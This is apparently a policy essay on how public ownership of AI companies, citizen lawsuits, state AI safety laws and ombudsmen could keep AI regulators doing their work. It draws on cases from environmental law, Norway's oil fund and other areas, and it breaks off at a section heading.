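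None of these ideas had become policy by the end of the summer. S. 4825 went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. On 24 August Zuckerman still described a federal AI fund as something Trump might create.

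Polling suggests that the idea is more popular with the public than with Congress. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69% of whom favoured making the companies "transfer 50% of their stock" to a publicly owned fund. Stanciuc cautions that question wording can affect the answers, and many people might be less keen if they first heard that the plan could discourage investment. The result also concerns taking shares from companies, so it can't show whether people who had been receiving $1,000 a year would support a regulator whose decision might reduce that payment.

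### Who would hold the votes

Under S. 4825, citizens would receive money but, unlike ordinary shareholders, could not vote on who runs the companies. A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote on the public's behalf.

The commission would have seven members: a chair, a vice chair, one member to represent labour, and one each for the management of large funds, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The president would nominate them from a list Congress provided, the Senate would have to confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party.

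With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need other shareholders' votes to pass one. It would own half of every class of stock, so founders could not keep control by holding shares with extra votes.

The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, so it would not have to vote for whatever made the most money. American Action Forum notes that the commission would also appoint representatives to each company's board, who would have to pursue these goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Other shareholders could not hold them liable for doing so. On paper, the bill would separate the people who cast the votes from the people who want larger payments.

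The commission's independence is less certain. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss its members at will, like those of the Federal Trade Commission, though the courts would first have to decide whether voting the government's shares counts as executive power. If it does, a president with a compliant commission could influence every large AI company through half of each company's votes. That would make the commission a more attractive target for political takeover than a testing centre with a budget of $10 million.

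OpenAI's reported offer would raise a simpler version of this problem. If the company gave the government ordinary shares with no commission to manage them, the administration that regulates OpenAI would presumably also vote as one of its owners.

### What a safety delay would cost each person

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a half share in the qualifying companies would be worth $7 trillion. Five per cent of that each year is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

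Finding the cash for the promised $1,000 payments would be difficult. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, reports that the fund could not sell its stock and that Sanders expected the money to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. The S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Many AI companies, including some of the most valuable, don't yet make a profit. Sanders acknowledged this but pointed out that the public would have paid nothing for the shares. Still, people waiting for their $1,000 would want the companies to become profitable quickly, and testing rarely helps companies do that.

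Suppose an oversight body delays a new generation of models until developers fix a dangerous fault, and investors respond by cutting the companies' value by a tenth. The fund loses $700 billion. If its value doesn't recover, the yearly distribution falls by $35 billion, or about $103 a person.

In their cost-benefit analyses, US regulators typically assume that people would pay about $13 to reduce their chance of dying by one in a million. At that price, the $103 a year that the delay would cost each recipient is worth a reduction of about eight in a million. A self-interested recipient should therefore support the delay if it prevents at least 2,700 deaths a year across the country, about a fifteenth of the number of deaths on American roads.

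The risk of a single catastrophe should be weighed against the whole loss. Each person's share of the missing $700 billion is about $2,060, which at the same price would buy a one-time reduction in the risk of death of about one in 6,300. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing them should accept the delay even if it only lowers that chance to 0.98%. But someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 should oppose the delay even if it would remove the risk completely.

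The same people might judge the delay differently if they put a lower dollar value on safety. Poorer people can usually afford to pay less to avoid a small risk. If they would pay $5 for each one-in-a-million reduction, the delay would have to reduce the yearly risk by about 21 in a million to be worthwhile. But these calculations leave out injuries, lost jobs and any concern for one's children, all of which would strengthen the case for the delay.

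A public share would not turn people against every safety rule, either. In the earlier example, a testing rule gave each American $100 worth of safety and cost the companies $10 billion. If the public owned half of the companies, it would bear $5 billion of that cost, or about $15 a person, so each person would still come out about $85 ahead. Owners might also judge some rules more sensibly than people who bear none of the cost.

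For people who take the risks of AI seriously, the conflict is modest. But they would see the payment in their bank account and have no record of the accidents they avoided. A company fighting the delay could tell a family of four that regulators were about to cost it $400 a year. Canadian opponents of the carbon charge won with a similar message, even though most households were gaining from the rebate.

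A smaller stake would reduce the conflict but also the benefit. If the companies in Sanders's plan each gave 5% instead of 50%, the fund would pay about $100 a person, and the same delay would cost each recipient only $10. People could ignore a $10 loss, but a $100 payment may also be too small to motivate them to defend the oversight body.

### Norway's suspended ethics rules

Norway is an example of a public owner loosening its rules to keep shares in technology companies. Its oil fund invests in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries. An independent Council on Ethics used to recommend that the fund avoid certain companies, such as those that made nuclear weapons or contributed to serious human rights abuses. Norges Bank, the central bank, which manages the fund, decided whether to follow the advice.

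In the summer of 2025 Norwegians were furious to learn that the fund had invested in companies linked to Israel's war in Gaza. The pensions magazine IPE describes the "hasty series of divestments" that followed. Politicians then realised that the same rules could force the fund to sell Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, because they did business with the Israeli government.

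Norway's parliament voted by 85 to 17 on 4 November 2025 to change the oil fund's divestment rules. Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reports that the change was meant to reduce the risk of having to sell global technology giants. The governing Labour Party voted against its own allies in parliament. Three days later the government appointed a committee to review the rules. The Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) quotes Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg as saying that a review was necessary "to safeguard the pension fund".

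The government replaced the rules with interim ones while the committee worked. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* says the council could still assess companies by the old criteria and pass its findings to Norges Bank, but could no longer advise the bank to exclude them or put them under observation. *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, also from the Council on Ethics, adds that the council would publish any advice to readmit a company, but not these assessments. The public therefore could not read the council's warnings about companies whose shares the fund still owned.

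The committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) sets out its main proposals. When the council finds a risk of serious ethical breaches, Norges Bank should normally try to influence the company as a shareholder first, and exclude it only if that fails. The council would stay independent but would permanently stop recommending what to do. The bank would continue to publish its exclusions and the reasons for them.

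There is a reasonable case for this plan, because a fund that sells its shares also gives up its votes, and the buyer may not care about human rights. But the institution responsible for the fund's returns would decide how to respond to the council's findings. Schjerva (2026) argues in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* that Google, Microsoft, Tesla and other large technology companies may in practice be largely safe from exclusion. Norway has not yet adopted the plan. The government will consult the public before making its own proposal, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party, said the report showed "what a mistake it was" to suspend the council's role. However, much of the anger concerned a separate proposal to let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons.

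The financial motive was strong, because the fund pays for around a fifth of the government's budget. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, an analysis for the public broadcaster NRK, Tollersrud (2026) asks whether a welfare state that depends on the world's stock markets can keep its ethical principles. Norwegians receive no dividend, so the vote is weak evidence of how citizens who did would behave if a safety rule threatened their payments. It is better evidence of how politicians behave, since they have to find the money when returns fall.

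American pressure may also explain the vote. In September 2025 the US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the fund's decision to exclude Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel used in Gaza and the West Bank. The fund has more than half its money in the United States, so Norway had good reason to fear retaliation. Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* (2026) reports that the central bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, warned of a gap between what Norwegians and foreigners expected of the fund. Schjerva's title, translated as "Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?", suggests a similar explanation.

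The Council on Ethics advised one investor about what to own and did not oversee technology. Its concern in 2025 was war rather than dangerous software. Microsoft could have carried on unchanged after Norway sold its shares, whereas an AI regulator might stop a release. This difference makes Norway's case less like AI oversight, but it also means a regulator could threaten an owner's returns more directly than the council did.

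### The conflict-of-interest objection and its replies

Critics of a public share worry most that governments would both own AI companies and regulate them. Zuckerman warns that a fund may protect the companies from regulation and competition. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the same concern about OpenAI's reported offer. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would have incentives to keep the companies from ever failing. An official who found that a leading model was unsafe would have to report a fault in a product that the government partly owned.

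The American Action Forum predicts industry capture similar to the kind George Stigler described. Companies could use the government's presence on their boards to press for rules that keep new competitors out. Existing companies and the public would then share the profits from weaker competition, and only newcomers and customers would have a clear reason to object.

The forum also dislikes the idea of one commission owning half of every competitor, because such an owner has little reason to want them to compete. People who fear that companies are racing to release unsafe models might see this as an advantage, since a common owner loses less when one company waits for a test and another takes its customers. But S. 4825 would forbid the commission from using its votes to "coordinate" how the companies compete, and a court might have to decide whether asking them all to wait for the same test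 broke that rule.

The objection can be overstated. The federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, so it gains when AI companies do well, and it regulates many other industries that pay the same tax. Public ownership would increase that financial interest and make it much easier for voters to see.

Sanders answers that a share would come with power, because the commission's votes would give the public "the ability to stand up and say no" (quoted in Mollenkamp). Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, likewise see public ownership mainly as a way to give people a say in how a few companies change their work and public life. They criticise the Trump administration for taking stakes in more than two dozen companies with hardly any public debate, and note that many other countries own parts of major firms, including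 Volkswagen.

But a public stake did not prevent misconduct at Volkswagen. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, and has two seats on the company's supervisory board. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, until American researchers and regulators exposed it in 2015. Shareholders can't use their votes to block a practice that managers have hidden from them. Before Lower Saxony's premier, Stephan Weil, spoke to the state parliament about the scandal, he sent Volkswagen a draft of the speech to check. Weil later said that the company had corrected only factual and legal points and that the criticism had stayed in. Even so, few people would want the head of an AI oversight body to send a developer a draft statement to check before making it public.

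Lower Saxony did not regulate car emissions, so the case can't show that ownership corrupted a regulator. It does suggest that shareholder votes are a poor substitute for inspections. The commission in S. 4825 could refuse to release a dangerous model, but it would need an independent body to identify the danger.

Spreading the public's money over the whole economy would also reduce the conflict. A fund that owned part of every large company would lose money if AI caused a banking crisis or shut down power grids, so its holders would have a reason to want AI companies restrained. Investors call such a fund a universal owner, because it bears the damage one of its companies does to the others.

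Investing the public's share in a broad index fund instead of only in AI companies helps less than it seems to, because AI companies make up so much of the stock market. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies with large investments in AI account for roughly a third of the S&P 500's value, up from just over a fifth in 2022. If a safety delay reduced those seven companies' value by a tenth and affected no others, a fund that tracked the index would lose about 3.3%. A $1,000 payout would fall by $33, compared with $100 if the fund held only those seven companies. The index fund would break even if the delay saved the remaining companies from a 5% loss. Norway already had a fund of this kind, with thousands of investments that a serious AI accident could damage, and parliament still voted to protect the fund's largest technology holdings.

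Taxing AI companies instead of owning shares in them would leave the government with no shareholder votes or board seats. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes on relevant companies could help finance a universal basic income. But a tax on profits brings in less money when profits fall, so people who depended on it would have much the same interest in those profits as shareholders. A fixed fee for each test would not depend on profits, but it could not raise anything close to $350 billion a year.

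## The right of citizens to sue

A citizen who owns part of an AI company may gain when testing stops, and one who receives a yearly payment may not notice that testing has stopped as long as the government keeps paying. A right to sue avoids both problems because its holder can ask a court to make the oversight body do its work. Americans have had such a right under environmental law since 1970, so there is half a century of experience with how people use and misuse it.

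### Suing the polluter and suing the agency

Most people who sue have to show that someone broke a duty owed to them personally. The Clean Air Act of 1970 instead lets "any person" sue to enforce air pollution rules. An article in the Environmental Law Reporter, *Second Circuit Holds Citizen Suit Central Enforcement Device* (1976), calls this citizen suit one of the Act's "most novel enforcement mechanisms". Congress put versions of it into the 1972 law on water pollution and several other statutes.

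The text of the provision, in OpenJurist's *42 USC 7604*, allows suits against two main kinds of defendant. One is a polluter that breaks an emission limit. The other is the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whom citizens can sue for neglecting a duty that the law gives the agency no choice about. A suit against a polluter runs as follows:

1. The citizen sends written notice of the violation to the polluter, the EPA and the state.
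2. Everyone waits 60 days, so that the polluter has time to comply and the government has time to act.
3. If the government has already taken the polluter to court and is pursuing the case diligently, the citizen can't start another one, but can join a case in federal court.
4. If the citizen wins, the judge can order the polluter to comply and to pay civil penalties. The penalties go to the federal government, though the judge can direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit health or the environment.
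5. The judge can also make the polluter pay for the citizen's lawyers and experts.

A regulator that is too close to a company can abuse the third step. In 1992 Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, whose hazardous waste incinerator was discharging too much mercury into a South Carolina river. Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state regulator to sue the company first, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The regulator and the company settled for $100,000 on the last day of the waiting period. A federal judge later decided that the state's lawsuit was not diligent prosecution and let the citizens' case go ahead.

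A suit against the EPA begins with the same notice and 60-day wait. The bar on duplicate cases doesn't apply, because the government is the defendant. In 1990, according to the notes on the statute at CustomsMobile, Congress let courts penalize polluters but did not allow penalties in suits against the EPA. It also let judges, after 180 days' notice, order the agency to take action it had unreasonably delayed. A citizen who wins against the EPA therefore gets a court order requiring the agency to act, and usually legal fees.

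A citizen's suit defends an agency's mission only if it is brought against the agency itself. Suing a polluter does the regulator's job for it. The air may get cleaner, but the regulator's vacant posts stay vacant, and a government that wants to cut it further can point out that private groups are already enforcing the law. When the Reagan administration cut back the EPA's enforcement in the early 1980s, environmental groups brought a wave of suits against water polluters, which protected some rivers but did not restore the EPA's staff.

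An early suit against the EPA had a more direct effect. The 1972 water law gave the agency a year to publish guidelines on how much waste industries could discharge. OpenJurist's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. E Train* reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to compel publication, and that in November 1973 a district court granted the relief it sought. The appeals court agreed that the EPA had a duty to publish, but wouldn't hold it to a rigid timetable if the agency could show that it needed more time to get the science right.

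### Commands with dates

Judges can enforce a duty only if the law states it precisely. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the US drug regulator to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In 2004 the Court added that judges can compel an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but not to improve how it does its job in general.

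The wording of a testing duty would therefore decide whether citizens could enforce it.

| Wording of the law | What a judge could do if no test took place |
|---|---|
| The centre may evaluate advanced models | Nothing, because the centre was free to decline |
| The centre shall evaluate dangerous models | Possibly order a test, after long arguments about which models are dangerous and how much delay is reasonable |
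| The centre shall test each model above a set size within 60 days of its release and publish the results | Check the date and order the test |

The American AI testing centre works under voluntary agreements, so a citizen would have nothing to enforce. A statute like the one in the table's last row would give citizens something to enforce, even if the centre's director had no protection from dismissal.

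A court order still can't give an agency more money. In late 2000 the US Fish and Wildlife Service announced that it would stop listing new endangered species for most of the following year. Lawsuits had forced it to map the habitats of species already on the list, which would use up nearly all of its listing budget. The judges had enforced the law correctly in each case, but together the cases let the plaintiffs choose the agency's priorities. An AI testing centre with $10 million a year could end up spending it on whichever models people sued over.

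### What the suits achieved and why Congress allows them

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted an average of 155 environmental suits a year against the EPA between 1995 and 2010. Defending them cost the Justice Department at least $3.3 million a year. The Treasury paid successful plaintiffs about $1.8 million a year in legal costs between 2003 and 2010, a small amount compared with the EPA's budget of billions of dollars.

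In 2014 the same office looked at suits over missed deadlines. The EPA had issued 32 major rules in the five years to June 2013, nine of them after settling such suits. The settlements set dates for the rules but did not dictate their content. The office concluded that the suits had a limited effect on rulemaking, which reassured people who feared that activists were writing the rules through secret deals. The findings are also encouraging for anyone who wants to defend an agency's mission, because more than a quarter of the major rules followed a lawsuit. It is impossible to tell from these figures how many of the nine the EPA would have issued anyway, or how much later.

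In *The Litigation State* (2010), the political scientist Sean Farhang found that Congress more often encourages private enforcement, by offering damages or legal fees to people who sue, when it is at odds with the president. Legislators who don't trust the president's appointees to enforce a law can give the job to plaintiffs, whom no president can dismiss. The Clean Air Act fits this pattern, since a Democratic Congress passed it under President Nixon, a Republican.

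Farhang's finding is a correlation, which he supports with the history of civil rights laws. If he is correct, citizens are most likely to get a right to sue when the legislature expects a political takeover. But the president can veto such a law, and a Congress that agrees with the president has little reason to pass one. Congress would then have to create the right before the government that lawsuits might embarrass takes office.

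### Who may bring a case

Even a well-drafted legal duty does not help citizens if the courts refuse to hear their case. The US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a person who sues must have standing. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Plaintiffs must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that affects them personally. The defendant's conduct must cause the injury, and a court must be able to remedy it.

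In *Lujan*, environmentalists objected that the US government no longer checked whether projects it funded abroad would harm endangered species. Two of them had visited threatened habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return one day. The Court ruled that this hope was too vague to count as an imminent injury. It also held that Congress could not use a citizen suit clause to let everyone sue simply because the government had broken the law.

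In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court considered whether citizens could sue Laidlaw, which had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge had found no proof that this damaged the environment, but local people testified that they had stopped swimming and fishing in the river because they were worried about the pollution. The Court held that their reasonable fear was enough to let them sue, since the test concerned harm to the plaintiffs rather than to the river. It also held that penalties would help them by discouraging further violations, even though the government would keep the money.

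*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made the test harder to meet. TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent false alerts about 1,853 of them to lenders and other businesses, and the Court let those people claim damages for the alerts. The other 6,332 could not claim damages, even though Congress had given them a right to sue, because the error had stayed in TransUnion's files. The Court decided, by five votes to four, that violating a person's legal rights is not in itself a concrete injury.

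### One chance in 200,000

AI oversight mostly deals with harm that has not happened yet. Two cases in the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, give the best idea of how judges treat a small risk spread over many people.

The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The EPA had allowed 16.8 million pounds of new production and consumption despite a treaty phasing the chemical out. The NRDC's expert expected this to cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers. An expert for the pesticide industry estimated that it raised each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000, while the EPA's expert estimated 1 in 129,000.

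The court had at first dismissed the case because the risk looked trivial when expressed per year. A lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000, spread over 70 years, is about 1 in 14 million annually. The judges changed their minds after the EPA's own expert said that annual figures weren't practical for this kind of harm. They inferred that two to four of the NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule, and found that enough to let the group sue. The NRDC then lost on the merits because the international decisions it relied on were not enforceable as US law.

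A year later the same court was much less receptive to Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members. After a series of fatal tyre failures, Congress had told the road safety agency to require a warning light for underinflated tyres. Public Citizen and two other groups persuaded a court to throw out the agency's first rule, issued in 2002. The second rule let the light come on up to 20 minutes after the pressure fell too low, and Public Citizen sued again because it thought drivers needed better protection.

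In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the *TransUnion* opinion, accepted that a car crash is a concrete and personal injury however many people face the same danger. But he found that nobody could say which of Public Citizen's 130,000 members would crash, or when, and that their remote risks did not add up to an imminent injury. If they did, he reasoned, "virtually any citizen" could challenge almost anything an agency did. Because the court's earlier decisions allowed some claims about risk, he asked Public Citizen to show that the agency's rule substantially increased its members' risk and that the resulting risk was substantial.

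In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the D.C. Circuit rejected figures from a statistician Public Citizen had hired and dismissed the case. The statistician had included recalled tyres, which often fail because of defects rather than low pressure. The analysis also counted the cars in which the low-pressure warning light would have come on earlier under the group's preferred standard, but not the 39% in which it would have come on later.

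| | Methyl bromide case | Tyre case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Nonfatal skin cancer | Death in a crash |
| Claimed lifetime risk per person | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000 | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 12,000 |
| Members of the group | Nearly 500,000 | 130,000 |
| Members the risk implies would be harmed | 2 to 4 | About 2 to 11 |
| Standing | Yes | No |

Public Citizen therefore claimed a larger risk of a worse harm and still lost. In the methyl bromide case, the experts on both sides had used the same model and disagreed only about details, whereas in the tyre case the two sides' experts disputed the whole calculation. The judges' attitudes also mattered. Sturkie and Logan (2011) studied four of the court's decisions on increased risk between 2006 and 2008 and found that its analysis varied with the nature of the case. Two of the three judges in the tyre case wrote that they would have turned away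 all such claims if they had been following only the Supreme Court. Some other appeals courts have been more willing to hear them.

### An AI regulator that skips a test

Suppose a federal law requires a regulator to test every leading AI model within 60 days of release, to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator skips a dangerous model, and a citizen sues.

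Death in an epidemic would be a concrete and personal injury, but the citizen would need an expert to estimate how much the missing test had raised the risk. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 would be twice the lower figure in the methyl bromide case, and many AI researchers would put the danger from untested models higher. Opponents would ask where the number came from, since there is no record of epidemics caused by AI to match the years of crash records that tyre experts had to argue over.

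The citizen would also have trouble proving cause and remedy. The epidemic would happen only if a criminal used the model and other defences failed, and a test might find nothing or fail to stop the release. *Lujan* helps a little, because the Court noted that someone living next to the site of a proposed dam can insist on the environmental study the law requires, even if the study might not change the decision. But it is unclear who would count as a neighbour of a model that people can use anywhere in the world.

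A duty to publish the results would be easier to enforce than a duty to test. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters sued the federal election regulator for failing to treat a lobbying group as a political committee, a status that would have required the group to disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court let them sue because they wanted information that, in their view, the law entitled them to see. *TransUnion* suggests that people must also suffer some consequence from not having the information. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model, or a researcher who studies its dangers, could probably show such a consequence.

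A law could also give citizens standing by paying each of them a fixed sum that stops whenever the regulator misses a required test. Each missed test would then cost every citizen money, and federal courts normally treat even a small financial loss as an injury. The payment might thus provide the standing that a right to sue may lack on its own, and the right to sue might solve the payout's free-rider problem, because one recipient's lawsuit could restore everyone's payment. No court has considered such a scheme, and a judge might see it as the kind of universal right to sue that *Lujan* rejected.

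State governments can establish standing in federal court more easily than individuals can. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a group of states and others successfully challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and the Supreme Court gave the states "special solicitude." State courts do not have to apply the federal standing test, so a state that set up its own AI oversight body could let any resident sue that body in state court.

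### Who can enforce the AI laws

American states have so far chosen not to do that. Their main laws on catastrophic risks from AI leave enforcement to officials. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that in California only the attorney general can sue for the penalties under SB 53, which run up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) has the attorney general bring these cases and expressly rules out private suits.

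Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same penalties and the same ban on private suits for Illinois's SB 315. Legislators added the ban late, by amendment, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the text that the state Senate passed, covers companies that fail to report a serious safety incident, commission an independent audit or follow their own safety framework.

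California has no express ban of this kind, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in its comparison of the three laws. Employees of AI developers there can also sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting dangers. But a member of the public who thinks a developer has broken SB 53 can't claim the penalties.

These laws cover developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, so the largest fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. The attorneys general are elected separately from the governors, which gives some protection against political takeover. But a citizen can't do much if an attorney general has other priorities, and none of the three laws creates a citizen suit against the officials who run the scheme. In New York, for example, the responsible office "shall establish" a way for the public to report safety incidents, according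 to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, but the sentence requiring this sets no deadline.

In the EU, the Commission and national authorities enforce the AI Act, and individuals can complain to the authorities. Since 2 August 2026, consumer groups and other approved bodies have also been able to sue companies that break the Act, as Matheson's *The Representative Actions Directive and the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* explains. These organisations must act on a not-for-profit basis and can ask for an order to stop the violation, for damages, or for both. They can seek an order without proving that any consumer lost money, so they avoid much of the American difficulty with standing. Damages are harder to get, because someone has to identify the people who should receive them, and in several countries those people have to sign up to the case.

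These European suits are against companies, so they can't make the Commission's AI Office carry out an evaluation. Neither can a claim under the EU's revised rules on defective products, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (2024) reports that these rules make it simpler for people to sue the manufacturers of AI systems that harm them, but people can get compensation only after the harm has happened.

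American legislators have been more willing to let individuals sue over chatbots. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes three state laws on companion chatbots, which among other things require operators to respond when users talk about suicide. Californians injured by an operator's violation can claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Oregon's law is nearly identical, and Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law* notes that it gives the attorney general no role. Washington lets people sue under its general consumer protection law, but without a fixed sum.

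| Law | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty or fixed damages |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission; approved organisations on consumers' behalf | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
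| California SB 243, chatbots | Injured individuals | $1,000 per violation |
| Oregon SB 1546, chatbots | Injured individuals only | $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225, chatbots | Consumers, through the state's consumer law | No fixed sum |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Individuals | $1,000 per person, or $5,000 if intentional |

Individuals can sue when the harm has an identifiable victim, such as a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. For catastrophic risks, which could have millions of victims, they have to rely on the attorney general. This creates odd financial incentives. In California, an operator that broke a chatbot rule once with each of 1,000 injured users could owe them a total of $1 million, the same as the maximum penalty for a developer that failed to report a catastrophic safety incident.

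### Fingerprints and wage claims

Illinois gave legislators one of the strongest reasons to be wary of private suits. Its 2008 biometric privacy law requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. It let people enforce their rights without a large regulator. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over face recognition, and about 1.6 million users received roughly $400 each. The company shut the feature down in 2021.

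But the law didn't make clear how to count violations. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had workers scan a fingerprint to see their pay records. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, or nearly $1.8 million each, for scans that had not visibly harmed anyone. ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* quotes the company's warning of "annihilative liability".

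The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting damages to one award per person for each method of collection. Under that limit, 9,500 workers could claim at most $47.5 million, even if every violation was intentional. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending. As Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* puts it, Illinois businesses could now "breathe easier", though they must still ask for consent.

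Another biometric case was against Clearview AI, which had built a face recognition database from photographs on the internet and could not afford to pay damages to everyone in it. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that offered those people 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. People who had objected to the database would now gain if it sold well. A public share in AI companies would create the same conflict of interest.

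California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) lets workers sue employers for penalties that would otherwise go uncollected because the state has too few inspectors. The usual penalty is $100 per worker per pay period, so an employer that made the same mistake on 100 workers' fortnightly payslips for a year would owe $260,000. Until 2024, the state took 75% and the workers got 25%, or $650 each in this example. A worker could also sue over violations that had affected only colleagues, so a minor payslip error could lead to a lawsuit covering a company's entire payroll.

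Employers' groups got a proposal to repeal PAGA onto the November 2024 ballot, then withdrew it in return for a compromise. Workers can now generally sue only over violations they suffered themselves, and they receive 35% of the penalties. Employers that took all reasonable steps to comply before they received a complaint pay no more than 15% of the normal penalty. In the payslip example, such an employer would owe at most $39,000.

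PAGA also shows the risk of relying on lawsuits to make up for an underfunded agency. Workers must notify the state before they sue so that officials can investigate first. By the mid-2010s the state was receiving roughly 6,000 notices a year, and it estimated that its staff had reviewed or investigated fewer than 1% of those filed since the law began. The suits brought in penalties and helped pay for enforcement, but for more than a decade officials hardly ever used the notice period to act.

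### Environmental review and housing

Biometric and wage suits went wrong partly because of the money at stake, but California's environmental review suits caused trouble even though plaintiffs could not win damages. Under the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, public agencies must study a project's effects before approving it, and people who think the study is inadequate can challenge it in state court. Many of those who sue want to stop the project, and a delay of two or three years may be enough to do that even if they lose.

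The lawyer Jennifer Hernandez, whose firm represents developers, calculated that suits filed in 2020 challenged about 48,000 approved homes, just under half the number built in the state in a year. Studies for environmental groups, however, found that fewer than 200 of these suits are filed a year and that they affect a tiny share of projects. Both findings can be right because a single suit may challenge a plan for thousands of homes. Neither count includes the homes that builders never proposed because they expected a lawsuit.

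In one case, neighbours challenged the growth of the University of California, Berkeley, and a judge froze its enrolment. The university expected to admit about 3,000 fewer students in 2022, until the legislature changed the law that March. In June 2025 the state went further and exempted most new housing in built-up areas from the review.

Judges in these cases had to decide whether an agency had studied a project well enough, and an opponent can nearly always name something that deserved more study. The same would be true of AI tests. If citizens could sue because a test was inadequate, a developer could delay a rival's release by arguing that the regulator had tested the rival's model too leniently. Developers would have the lawyers to try this. Companies and their trade associations brought nearly half of the suits against the EPA that the Government Accountability Office counted.

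An AI law could avoid most such cases by letting citizens sue only when a test or report is overdue. But a captured regulator could then satisfy the court by publishing a worthless test on time.

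## Ombudsmen and the right to complain

Citizens who want a court to make a regulator publish an overdue report need standing, a precise legal duty to enforce and usually a lawyer. They need none of these to complain to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates how public bodies treat people. An ombudsman can also investigate conduct that may be legal, such as ignoring a letter or giving no reasons for a decision. But a complaint usually leads at most to a recommendation, which the public body can reject.

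Sweden created the first ombudsman in 1809, after army officers deposed the king. A new constitution let parliament appoint someone to check that judges and officials obeyed the law, and to prosecute those who didn't. Sweden's parliamentary ombudsmen now receive around 10,000 complaints a year. They can still prosecute officials, but they nearly always publish criticism instead.

### From complaint to recommendation

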